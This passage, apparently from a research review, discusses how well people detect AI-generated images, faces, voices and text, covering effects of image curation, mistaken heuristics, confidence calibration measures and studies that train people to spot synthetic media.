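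When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, recognition of images with functional faults rose by 18 percentage points, compared with 11 points for images with anatomical or stylistic faults. Many of these images therefore contained better cues that people could use, but only by looking beyond the main subject. Someone who scrolls past an image in a second will depend on the cues that are quickest to spot, which developers and careful users have most reason to remove.

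Average accuracy varied little with the type of scene. Visitors recognised 73% of AI portraits, 77% of full-body pictures, 76% of posed groups and 73% of candid groups. Candid groups, the most complex scenes, were recognised about as often as portraits, although Kamali and colleagues conclude that complex scenes are easier because more can go wrong in them. The type of scene made a clearer difference among the most deceptive images. About 16% of portraits were in the hardest tenth of the AI images, compared with 3% of posed groups. Leaving out the most obvious fakes may also have hidden part of the advantage of complex scenes, since the researchers found visible faults hardest to avoid in images other than portraits.

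Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *MIRROR* that people judge an image by comparing it with what they know about the real world rather than depending on generator artifacts, and that this knowledge remains useful when generators change. They tested 50 people on images from 27 generators. Computer-vision experts who didn't specialise in detecting fakes did much better than laypeople, and laypeople improved when they could see real reference images.

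Both results fit this account, but neither rules out that people relied on artifacts. Computer-vision experts have probably seen many generated images as well as many real ones, and a reference photograph can help someone notice an artifact. The two explanations also overlap, since a six-fingered hand is both a common error in a particular generation of models and a departure from reality. Knowing how hands work will always make such a hand suspicious, so Liu and colleagues are probably right that this kind of knowledge stays useful longer than a memory of older artifacts such as waxy skin. But it won't help with an image in which all the hands are normal, and models can improve until no such faults remain.

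### How much of the decline is curation

Every result so far depends on which images the researchers chose to show, so falling accuracy might reflect better selection as well as better generators. A reader quiz on AI art, Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, had a median score of 60%. Its author had excluded AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands, and warns that this makes the quiz unrepresentative because many AI images have such errors. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports that people were right 54% of the time about carefully selected Midjourney images. Das gives the same percentage for the newest models, so we can't tell from the score alone whether it results from careful selection or better generators.

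Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of selection directly. They took 39 AI images from the main phase, ranging from very deceptive to fairly obvious, reran each prompt at least 11 times, and put all 482 new images on the website. The hand-picked originals were harder to recognise than 84% of the new images. In 35 of 39 cases, visitors recognised the original less often than the average image from the same prompt.

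The effect was largest for the most deceptive originals. Recognition of the new images was 31 percentage points higher where visitors had recognised the original 30% to 50% of the time, but only 4 points higher where they had recognised it more than 80% of the time. The most convincing images were therefore partly the result of luck, and the generator couldn't produce them on demand. Selection lowered recognition by about 8 points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly.

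Das's figures fall by 17 points, so selection can produce a difference as large as the one between early Midjourney and models from 2025 onwards, even when the generator stays the same. The comparison is limited because the 39 originals included more of the extremes than a random sample would have. Still, a trend across model generations is convincing only if the images from each generation were selected in the same way.

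Selecting which images to show can also hide real differences between tools. On portraits, Kamali and colleagues found similar recognition rates for Midjourney (76%), Stable Diffusion (74%) and Firefly (73%), perhaps because one team kept generating and discarding images from each tool until the results looked convincing. The weaker tool may have just needed more attempts.

A researcher could answer the objection by running the same prompts through an old and a new generator and keeping the first image each time. The same people would then judge all the images in one session, mixed with a single set of photographs. Any fall in recognition would come from the generator, since the judges, photographs and selection method would be identical. Repeating the test with the best of ten images from each generator would show how much harder selection makes the images to recognise. Both generators need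 the same prompts because Kamali and colleagues found that some prompts consistently produced images that were easy to recognise.

Outside the laboratory, the distinction matters less to the viewer. Someone who wants to deceive will pick the best of many attempts, so the viewer sees curated images whichever process removed the cues. The processes differ in how much work they require of the deceiver. In 2024, a person had to sort through many images to find a convincing one, which Kamali and colleagues describe as a bottleneck for producing fakes in large numbers. A generator that produces a convincing image on the first attempt removes this bottleneck.

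### AI faces that look more human than human ones

People can also interpret a cue in the wrong direction. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, asked 124 adults to judge 100 AI-made and 100 real faces, all white. Participants judged 66% of the AI faces to be human, but only 51% of the real ones. This gives a d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, of about −0.39, which is worse than chance.

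To find out why, Miller and colleagues asked another 610 adults to rate the faces on qualities such as proportion, familiarity and memorability, without telling them that some were artificial. The AI faces were better proportioned, looked more familiar and were less memorable. These are signs of an average face, which a generator trained on many portraits tends to produce. When the researchers compared the ratings with the earlier judgments, they found that participants had treated these same qualities as evidence that a face was human.

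A machine-learning model that used the ratings could classify the faces with 94% accuracy, so they contained plenty of information about their origin. In lens model terms, predictability was high and the people's matching was negative. The 94% figure somewhat overstates what a viewer could have achieved, because the model used ratings averaged over many people, and one person's impression of a face's proportions is much less stable.

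Artifacts in older AI images probably help explain the mistake. Early AI portraits had crooked glasses and lopsided ears, so a regular, well-proportioned face was some evidence of a real person. Once generators stopped making those errors, a regular face became evidence that the portrait was AI-made.

The result is limited because the AI faces came from an older generator, StyleGAN2, and from an earlier study whose researchers had excluded images with obvious rendering errors. Miller and colleagues also reanalysed that study's data and did not find the effect for non-white faces. They suggest that the generator made more realistic white faces because its training images were mostly of white people. Högemann and colleagues' FLUX.1-dev images are a similar case that doesn't involve faces, though there were only five.

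Unlike a cue that has vanished, a cue that judges read backwards can still help them once they correct for it. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that researchers at the Australian National University, where the work on hyperrealism began, have since trained people to spot AI faces by attending to six characteristics, in some cases with near-perfect accuracy.

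### Wrong intuitions about AI writing

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found a similar problem with text. In six experiments, about 4,600 people read short self-descriptions like those on dating, home-rental and freelancing websites, some written by people and the rest by language models from before ChatGPT. Participants correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a description only slightly more than half the time.

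Features of the text still predicted which descriptions they would call human. They associated first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family with human authors, although these features did not reliably distinguish the human descriptions from the artificial ones. Kamali and colleagues mention another mistaken belief, from research on AI text, that grammatical errors point to a machine.

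Because many people shared these rules, a model could exploit them. Jakesch and colleagues used the earlier judgments to select AI descriptions with features people associate with human writing. New participants judged those descriptions to be human-written more often than descriptions people had actually written. As in RLHF, the selected text could match judges' expectations better without becoming more like real human writing.

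The participants in these experiments had little chance to learn better rules. Most had probably read very little text that they knew came from a language model, and self-descriptions are short. Their rules seem to come from a general idea of machines as cold and impersonal. That is a reasonable guess for someone who has never seen the output, but it is a poor description of models trained on millions of personal web pages.

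### Readers who use language models every day

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) reached a very different result, which they summarise in their title, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. They paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles in English, half of them AI-made, and to explain each decision in a paragraph. Readers who seldom used language models did little better than chance. Among five readers who often used them for writing, the majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. These five had no special training, and the researchers didn't tell them whether their answers were right.

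The results may differ from those of Jakesch and colleagues because articles are much longer than profiles and give a reader more evidence, or because the models were different. The comparison within the study is more informative, because frequent and infrequent users judged the same kind of article from the same model and only the frequent users did well. That doesn't prove that using models improved their judgment. People who write with AI for a living may already have been unusually attentive readers, and five is a small sample.

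Experience is nevertheless a likely explanation, because frequent users see many examples of text that they know is AI-written, and most judges do not. Someone who asks a chatbot for several drafts a day sees hundreds in a few months, usually from the current model. This gives them the kind of feedback that participants had in the lens model experiments.

The frequent users relied heavily on what they called AI vocabulary, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed predictable sentence patterns, quotations in which everyone sounded equally formal, and tidy, optimistic conclusions. Some of their reasons concerned the whole article, such as a lack of originality or uniform formality. A list of forbidden words can remove the AI vocabulary, but making an article original is much harder.

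Russell and colleagues tested how robust these cues were by trying to remove them. In one set of articles, a model paraphrased the AI text. In another, they gave OpenAI's o1-pro model guidance, based on the readers' own explanations, about which signs to avoid. The result of one error in 300 includes both sets. A judge who relied only on telltale words should have failed on these articles, so the readers must have had other cues. They seem to have used several partly independent cues that didn't all disappear at once, which is what a reviewer needs in a changing environment.

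The majority vote hides some individual mistakes. If five readers make independent errors and each misjudges 7% of the articles, their majority vote will be wrong on only about one article in 300. A teacher who reads essays alone, with the same error rate, would misjudge about 21 in 300.

### How the telltale style changes

The best-known signs of AI text have changed. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for words that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated from words such as "delves" and "underscores" that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Such counts work well for a large collection of texts but are weaker evidence about any single abstract, because people used these words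 before chatbots did.

Publicity weakened the most famous cue, the word "delve". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that it became much less frequent in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after commentators identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024. It is unclear from the counts whether researchers deleted it from their drafts or newer models produced it less often, but in either case a reader who looks for it will catch less AI text. "Delve" was an excellent cue because it was unusual, which also made it easy to notice and remove. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, continued to spread. It is so ordinary that nobody bothers to delete it, and for the same reason a reader learns almost nothing from seeing it once.

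Many readers came to treat the long dash as a sign of ChatGPT, and users complained that the chatbot kept using it even when they told it not to. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now obey that instruction. Users can therefore remove the cue with one sentence in the settings, so its absence is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Long dashes were never conclusive evidence of AI writing either, since many people like them.

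Further training can remove broad stylistic habits as well as single words or punctuation marks. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared two ways of making a model imitate well-known authors. When they gave the model instructions and examples, automatic detectors flagged 97% of its passages as AI-made. When they trained it further on an author's complete works, the detectors flagged only 3%. Expert readers strongly preferred passages by human writers to those from the instructed model, but they preferred the further-trained model's passages to the human ones. The researchers attribute much of this reversal to the loss of stylistic habits such as a high density of clichés.

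This result shows that training can change the usual AI style. That style comes largely from the way developers train language models for general use, so someone who has access to the training process and wants to hide the style can change it. Readers who learn their cues from ordinary chatbots get no practice with text from a model like this. The result concerns preference and automatic detection, however, so it doesn't show that Russell and colleagues' five readers would have failed.

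### What it costs to keep up

Current experience can keep a judge's knowledge of cues up to date, at least for text, but Högemann and colleagues found no clear effect of using AI tools, editing images or working with visual media on how well people recognised AI images. People who had used AI image tools got 32.4 of the 50 images right on average, compared with 30.9 for those who hadn't. Perhaps people learn less from asking for a picture and glancing at the result than from editing a draft line by line.

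Judges have to keep practising, because newer models have already replaced the ones that Russell and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and o1-pro. A reader who stopped using language models in early 2025 would still know the habits of that year's models but might not realise which ones had disappeared. Having five people read 300 articles also takes 1,500 readings, each with a written explanation, and few schools or publishers could afford this for everything they receive. A single quick reader is cheaper but will miss more AI-made text and wrongly accuse more people. False accusations may also become more likely as people pick up phrases from chatbots, because a word that human writers adopt becomes a worse cue even if models keep using it.

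## Whether judges' confidence falls when their accuracy does

Judges have little reason to put effort into keeping up with new cues unless they notice the old ones failing. They also won't ask for help with a case they feel sure about. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research from finance, medicine and education that links overconfidence to looking for less information.

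### How researchers measure confidence

Suppose a judge classifies 100 images as real or AI-made and says each time how likely she is to be right.

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Number right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 95% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

A calibration curve plots the share of judgments that are correct against the judge's stated confidence. Perfectly calibrated judges are right 60% of the time when they say they are 60% confident, and likewise at every other level, so their curve is a diagonal line. This judge's curve lies below the diagonal. Her average confidence is 75% but she is right 62% of the time, so she is overconfident by 13 percentage points.

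That average can hide errors that cancel out, such as too much confidence about some images and too little about others. Researchers therefore also use the expected calibration error, which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reviews. It averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to rows with more judgments. Here it is also 13 points, because the judge is overconfident in every row.

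A separate question is whether a judge is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. One measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that her confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This judge scores 0.57.

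A judge can do well on either measure and badly on the other. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but who is 99% confident in every wrong one. A colleague who knew this habit could still use the ratings to spot the wrong answers. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't show which answers to check.

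The AUROC also depends on how hard the task is, since a person who is purely guessing can't know which guesses were lucky. A measure called meta-d′ accounts for this. It is the d′ at which an ideal judge's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the real judge's does. If a judge has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.5, her confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind her verdicts.

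The rating scale limits what a study can show. Many researchers ask judges to rate their confidence from one to five, but they can't subtract percentage accuracy from an average rating of 3.7 to measure overconfidence. On a scale from 0 ("not confident at all") to 100, someone guessing between two answers may enter 10 to report low confidence, but will look underconfident because guessers are right half the time.

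### Why confidence can survive the loss of a cue

The reviewer in the earlier worked example judged programs mainly by how clumsy the code looked. Suppose she bases her confidence on how far a program's score is from her threshold, and long experience with the old model has taught her how often she is right at each distance. With that model, she is right 87% of the time and is 87% sure on average.

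When the new model's faulty programs start to look as tidy as its sound ones, the judge's accuracy falls to 56%, assuming half the programs are still faulty. Her average confidence falls only to 85%, because she always felt safest approving very tidy programs, and many of the faulty ones are now very tidy too. When she approves a faulty program, she is now 85% sure on average, up from 72%.

This can happen even to a careful, modest judge, because her confidence comes from the same cues as her verdicts. When a cue stops working, both become less reliable. She might notice that she now flags only 19% of programs, down from half. But she would also flag fewer if the new model made fewer mistakes, and she would probably prefer that explanation.

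### Confident guesses about faces

*Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, with 89 controls. Each participant judged 200 faces and rated their confidence in each decision from 0 to 100, according to *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026). Half the faces were photographs of white men and women, and half were AI-made faces of similar gender, posture and expression. The researchers had screened out images with obvious flaws.

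The controls were right 50.7% of the time and the super-recognisers 57.3%. The controls were more motivated and better at recognising faces than typical members of the public. Dunn and colleagues write that super-recognisers beat the controls by 7% and a typical sample by 15%. The 7% is evidently in percentage points. If the 15% is too, typical people were right only about 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing and fits the earlier finding that people often take AI faces for human ones.

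Gilbert reports that people were consistently confident in their ability to spot AI faces, even when their performance didn't justify it. Neither Gilbert nor Dolan gives an average confidence rating, so their accounts don't show how overconfident people were. Dolan adds that super-recognisers were more often right when they felt highly confident, while the controls' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

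The lack of a relationship between confidence and accuracy among the controls is weaker evidence of poor self-assessment than it seems. They scored almost at chance, so most of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses that nobody could have picked out. But they could still have known that they were guessing, and apparently they did not.

The researchers blame this misplaced confidence on cues that used to work, such as distorted teeth and merged glasses. Amy Dawel, one of the psychologists, says that many people trust their judgment because they have played with popular tools like ChatGPT or DALL·E, whose faces are less realistic than those from the most advanced face generators. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The participants judged one set of faces at one time, so we don't know whether their confidence would have been justified a few years earlier.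 The only cue Dolan describes the controls using is apparent age. They tended to assume that older-looking faces were real, a mistaken belief that doesn't obviously come from the flaws in earlier AI faces.

### The same people judging faces and voices

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, gave 172 adults aged 18 to 30 two tasks of different difficulty. In one, they saw 20 photographed faces and 20 faces generated by Adobe Firefly, each for 2.75 seconds. In the other, they heard 20 recorded voices and 20 AI clones of other speakers' voices, once each. They got feedback on a few practice examples before each task but none after that.

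| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| d′ | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| AUROC for confidence | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Participants were much worse at judging voices than faces, yet felt slightly more confident about the voices. Their confidence was nearly the same for real and synthetic items, averaging 3.75 and 3.73 for faces and 3.79 and 3.80 for voices.

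Confidence seems to have been largely a personal habit. People's confidence about faces accounted for 66% of the variation in their confidence about voices, while their skill at one task accounted for only 2% of the variation in their skill at the other. Some of the 66% may reflect how people use rating scales, since two equally confident people may give different ratings.

The AUROC for voices is slightly below 0.5, which would mean that people were more confident when they were wrong. However, Ivory and colleagues also report slightly higher average confidence for correct voice judgments (3.83) than for incorrect ones (3.74). These differences are small and in opposite directions, so in practice a listener's confidence did not indicate whether the listener was right.

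Some listeners may have been using an outdated cue. Those who said they relied on inflection, the rise and fall of the speaker's voice, were more likely to judge voices human but were no more accurate. Those who said they listened for breathing were more accurate. Ivory and colleagues suggest that people expect synthetic speech to sound flat because they have heard so much older text-to-speech. That would be a good example of confidence based on an earlier generation of models, but the evidence is listeners' own accounts of the cues they used and one modest result among the eight features tested.

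### The same people judging five generators

Faces and voices differ in many ways besides difficulty. Högemann and colleagues' study of landscapes, buildings and interiors is a closer test because it kept the task the same and varied only the generator. Participants' accuracy was 58 points lower for FLUX.1-dev than for Kolors, but their average confidence was only 6 points lower (65 out of 100, compared with 71).

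For the other four generators, people were generally surer when they were right, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.69. For FLUX.1-dev the AUROC was 0.42, and the most confident judgments were the least accurate, with confidence exceeding accuracy by almost 80 points at the top of the scale. Sending the images these participants doubted to a second reviewer would have missed many of their worst mistakes. A cue that people read backwards would produce this pattern, because the more strongly an image shows it, the surer and more wrong they become.

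The study included only five images from FLUX.1-dev, so the exact figures could change a good deal with a different selection. Participants' confidence stayed nearly level across the images. This could happen even if the images looked different to them, as long as nothing about the harder ones made them feel they were guessing.

Experience with AI image tools did not prevent this. Högemann and colleagues assessed participants' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always saying "50%" gives 0.25. Participants overall scored 0.259. Those who had used AI image tools scored 0.280, compared with 0.228 for those who hadn't, although the groups' accuracy did not differ reliably. This fits Dawel's suspicion about people who have played with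 popular tools. The scores are only a rough guide, because participants rated their confidence from "not confident at all" upwards and may not have meant the numbers as probabilities.

### Studies in which people did better

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* reports much more encouraging results. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits, half of them real and half made by ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3. They were right 85% of the time on average. After the last portrait, but before seeing their scores, they rated their ability to detect AI on a five-point scale.

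People who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. The rank correlation was 0.41 among phone users and 0.27 among computer users, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers. Older phone users were also less confident, which statistically accounted for part of their lower accuracy. A reanalysis in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* found that d′, which measures sensitivity, fell with age, while the criterion, which measures bias towards one answer, stayed close to zero. The older participants were therefore less able to tell real images from AI-generated ones, and not simply more inclined to answer "real".

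A correlation between people shows that better judges felt more confident than worse ones, but everyone could still be overconfident. Asking about confidence only once, at the end, also can't show whether people knew which of their answers were wrong. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) asked about confidence in the same way in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* and found no significant relationship between confidence and accuracy, which was about 65%. But they had only 54 participants, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.27 about half the time.

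Xue and colleagues provide the best evidence against general overconfidence. In November 2025, they showed 973 US adults 18 short videos each, half made by humans and half by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Before seeing any, participants expected to get 62% right, and they got 62.5% right, so they did not start with the blind assurance that Gilbert describes. Their average certainty about individual videos was 63.7%.

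The match in the averages may be partly luck, however. The quarter of participants with the lowest scores were right 45% of the time and 62% certain, while the top quarter were right 82% of the time and 67% certain. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since a score on 18 videos depends heavily on chance. Random variation alone would produce roughly two-thirds of the spread in scores that Xue and colleagues observed, so the bottom quarter must include many average judges who were unlucky. Even so, confidence varied much less than accuracy. The people whose certainty most exceeded their accuracy were also more inclined to call videos human-made, and so to miss AI videos.

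### Why the results differ

The portrait study's images were probably easier to recognise as AI-generated. Its researchers had ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 each recreate 70 real portraits from a written description, whereas Dunn and colleagues screened out images with obvious flaws. The generator also mattered within the portrait study, where phone users recognised 88% of the Imagen 3 portraits and 80% of the ChatGPT-4o ones. The participants were volunteers who found a game-like test through online communities and social media, so they may have been unusually interested in AI images. Feedback explains less of the difference, because participants received it only on four practice portraits, about as much as Ivory and colleagues gave theirs.

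These differences may affect accuracy more than confidence. Xue and colleagues cite experiments by Moore and Healy in which people overestimated their scores on difficult quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones. Judges of AI outputs would show the same pattern if they started from a general idea of their ability and adjusted it too little for the task. They would look overconfident about FLUX.1-dev, underconfident about Kolors and well calibrated about a set of moderately hard videos. The difficulty of the task would then be enough to explain overconfidence about the newest images, without assuming that judges are especially attached to old cues.

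Older people were less accurate and less confident in the portrait study, but in the video study their self-assessments did not fall in proportion to their performance. People who reported more AI use and greater AI literacy did better on the videos but also overrated themselves more.

### Lagging confidence or constant overconfidence

None of these studies shows that people stay as confident when a new generation of models makes them less accurate. To show that, researchers would need to find people whose confidence was justified with one generation and test them again on the next. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, retested 100 people, but only a week later and on the same images from an older generator. They wanted to know whether some people are consistently better at the task, and found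 that some are.

The comparison between generators shows only that, within one session and without feedback, people's confidence changed little when the images became much harder to recognise. If newer images replaced older ones overnight, confidence would probably change just as little at first. It could still fall over several months as people read news stories about convincing fakes, are fooled themselves or hear from friends who have been. The modest expectations of the video study's participants may mean this has already happened, but nobody asked the same people in 2022.

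A better experiment would test the same people every few months. Each time, they would judge images from the newest generator mixed with a fixed set of older AI images and photographs, and estimate their chance of being right about each one. If they were well calibrated on the old images but overconfident about the new ones, their confidence would be lagging behind the fall in their accuracy. If they were equally overconfident about both from the beginning, the change in models would not be the cause of their overconfidence. Repeated testing might make people more careful, so the researchers would also need to test newcomers in each round.

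## Experiments that train people to use different cues

Judges who don't notice that their cues have failed could still learn better ones if taught. Several research teams have tried this with short lessons about AI-made faces and photographs. These lessons may teach people to tell AI-made images from real ones, or only make them suspicious of every image.

### Lessons about flaws in AI faces

In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) trained 237 US adults to detect faces generated by StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. One group read a tutorial on three kinds of flaw: odd accessories, blotchy skin and distorted backgrounds. Another group looked at sets of real faces, each followed by an AI face of matching race and gender, to get a sense of how a generator works. A third group did both. Everyone judged 32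 faces before training, 32 after the first session and 32 after the second. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the average rates.

| | AI faces caught | Real faces flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52% | 36% | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| After one session | 71% | 41% | 0.79 | −0.16 |
| After two sessions | 70% | 43% | 0.70 | −0.18 |

Participants became more suspicious of real faces, but their sensitivity also nearly doubled after one session, so they had learned to see a difference between real and AI faces. The second session didn't help them catch any more AI faces.

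The growing suspicion was clearest among people who had studied only flaws. Among those in this group who had scored above the overall median before training, accuracy on real faces fell from 76% to 54%. High scorers usually do a little worse on a second test, but high scorers whose lessons also included real faces fell much less, to about 70%. Chen and colleagues suggest that people need labelled examples of real faces as well as AI ones. Someone who has seen flaws only in AI faces cannot know how often a real photograph shows an odd earring or a blurred background.

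Training did little to correct overconfidence. Participants rated their confidence on a scale from 50% ("by chance") to 100%. They were about 21 points too confident before training, 17 after one session and 19 after two. Their confidence about real faces stayed near 80% while their accuracy on those faces fell from 64% to 57%.

Chen and colleagues trained participants only on AI faces from StyleGAN3 but also tested them on StyleGAN2 faces. Sensitivity (d′) to both types improved by a similar amount. The published averages imply that participants first flagged 36% of StyleGAN2 faces as AI-generated, the same share as for real faces, which gives a d′ of 0. After one session they flagged 59%, for a d′ of 0.45. For StyleGAN3 faces, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.23. Chen and colleagues conclude that the new skills carried over poorly, since participants still caught far fewer of the StyleGAN2 faces,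 but participants had also been worse at detecting these before training.

So a lesson about one generator may help people judge another. The evidence is limited because the two generators are closely related, and people were taught about the newer one and tested on the older, rather than the reverse. There was also no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### Super-recognisers and a five-minute lesson

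In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave super-recognisers and ordinary adults a lesson of about five minutes. The lesson pointed out flaws in six StyleGAN3 faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and gave feedback on ten practice judgments. Different people took the test with and without the lesson, so practice on the test can't explain the results.

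| Group | AI faces caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Ordinary adults, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary adults, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Without training, super-recognisers performed at chance and ordinary adults performed below chance. The lesson raised sensitivity in both groups and removed their bias towards answering "real".

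Gray and colleagues treat the change in leaning (c) as a separate effect, but most of it may follow from the change in sensitivity (d′). If a lesson makes AI faces look more suspicious and the judge's threshold stays the same, c falls by half the rise in d′. For super-recognisers, half the rise is 0.36 and c fell by 0.34, so they probably applied the same standard as before to faces that now looked different. Judging by their scores, they flagged roughly 37% of real faces without the lesson and 36% with it. For ordinary adults, c fell by 0.35, of which the rise in d′ explains only 0.21. They became somewhat more suspicious, flagging about 51% of real faces instead of 46%.

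In a second experiment, participants saw a real face and an AI face side by side and picked the AI one, so suspecting every face could not improve their scores. Trained super-recognisers picked correctly 64% of the time, compared with 54% for untrained ones. Trained ordinary adults picked correctly 48% of the time, compared with 42% for untrained ones. Both groups had therefore learned something about the faces, but training only brought ordinary adults up to the level of guessing.

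Trained participants also spent almost twice as long on each face in the first experiment, so some of the benefit may have come from looking longer, as it did for visitors to the public website described earlier.

Super-recognisers gained about as much from the lesson as everyone else. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers' natural advantage comes from something other than spotting flaws, since people who already spotted them should have had less to learn. The advantage may come from noticing how average a face is, since *Too good to be true* found that AI faces are more average than real ones and concluded that super-recognisers can detect this.

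Gray and colleagues warn that their lesson works only while the flaws remain, and expect its effect to shrink as generators improve. They cite two earlier studies of morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the document. In one, researchers left blurred hair and jawlines in the pictures, and training people to notice them improved detection. In the other, a different team removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs such as overly smooth skin, but the training had no effect.

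A generator's version number is a poor guide to how hard its faces are to detect. Gray and colleagues found StyleGAN3 faces harder to detect than StyleGAN2 faces had been in earlier studies, while Chen and colleagues found StyleGAN3 faces much easier. Chen and colleagues took their StyleGAN2 faces from a collection without obvious flaws, so the discrepancy is probably another effect of curation.

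### Thirty minutes with intelligence analysts

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson on 32 US government intelligence analysts. An expert spent 30 minutes showing them 50 AI-made images and 7 real ones, organised by the five types of fault from the earlier website study. The real images contained ordinary photographic flaws, such as compression marks, so that analysts would learn not to treat every flaw as a sign of AI. Each analyst judged about 40 images before the lesson and about 40 after it, making 2,544 judgments in total.

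The researchers divided the images into two sets, A and B. Some analysts judged A before the lesson and B after it, and the others did the reverse. If all the analysts had used the same order, higher scores on an easier second set could have been mistaken for a benefit of training.

Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%. They attribute most of this gain to real images, on which accuracy rose by an estimated 14 points. The estimated gain on AI images was 4 points and statistically uncertain. They also report that sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36 and that the response criterion (c) fell by 0.12, a shift towards answering "AI" that could be due to chance.

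These results conflict, because c should have risen if analysts had mainly stopped mistaking real images for AI ones. The conflict comes from how Kamali and colleagues calculated the gains. If set A is easier than set B, analysts who judged A first will seem to improve less than they did, and those who judged B first will seem to improve more than they did, by the same amount. Averaging the two groups' changes would cancel the difference in difficulty and leave the effect of training. The researchers instead subtracted one change from the other, which cancels the effect of training and leaves twice the difference in difficulty.

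Their published regression results give the change in accuracy for each group, in percentage points:

| | A first, then B | B first, then A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | +1 | +10 | +5.5 |
| Real images | −4 | +10 | +3 |
| AI images | +6 | +10 | +8 |

Training therefore adds about 5 or 6 points to a baseline of about 70%, and more of the gain comes from AI images than from real ones. Two other published results agree with this estimate. Analysts with no forensic experience gained 9.2 points, those with less than a year gained 5.4, and those with more than a year gained 2.0, which average 5.5. Gains of 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones would also produce almost exactly the signal detection results, which Kamali and colleagues did average over both groups.

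The largest reported gain, on portraits, has the same problem. Kamali and colleagues put it at 39.8 points, but analysts had judged 69.3% of portraits correctly before training, so a gain of that size would take them past 100%. Accuracy may still have improved most on portraits. The researchers also made a sounder comparison, of scores on each image before and after training, and portraits were prominent among the images with the largest gains. They suggest that analysts had relied on hands and body proportions, which close-ups rarely show, and then learned to look for waxy skin and excessive detail, which are easy to see at that distance.

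The main conclusion still holds after the correction. The analysts became better at telling AI images from photographs without mistaking more photographs for AI images. But every analyst received the lesson, so the experiment can't separate the lesson's effect from the effect of having already judged 40 images.

Analysts' written explanations suggest that they also changed their cues. The share that mentioned anatomy fell from 58% before training to 44% after, while mentions of functional faults, such as objects that couldn't work, rose from 30% to 39%. Mentions of stylistic faults rose from 13% to 20%. Before the lesson, analysts wrote comments such as "something looks off". Afterwards, one observed that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". Visitors to the public website had paid too little attention to functional faults, so the rise in mentions of them looks like a move towards better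 cues. The evidence is tentative because analysts wrote fewer than half as many comments after training and a language model sorted them into types. The only change clearly larger than chance was in mentions of violations of physics, such as impossible shadows and reflections, which fell from 20% to 7%.

### What kind of lesson works

A written list of warning signs seems to do little by itself. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg in which text-only checklists produced no significant improvement. They also describe a 2026 study in which Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel compared five ways to teach people about images from diffusion models. Annotated examples of flaws helped more than written tips, an error-spotting game, practice with feedback or an explanation of the technology.

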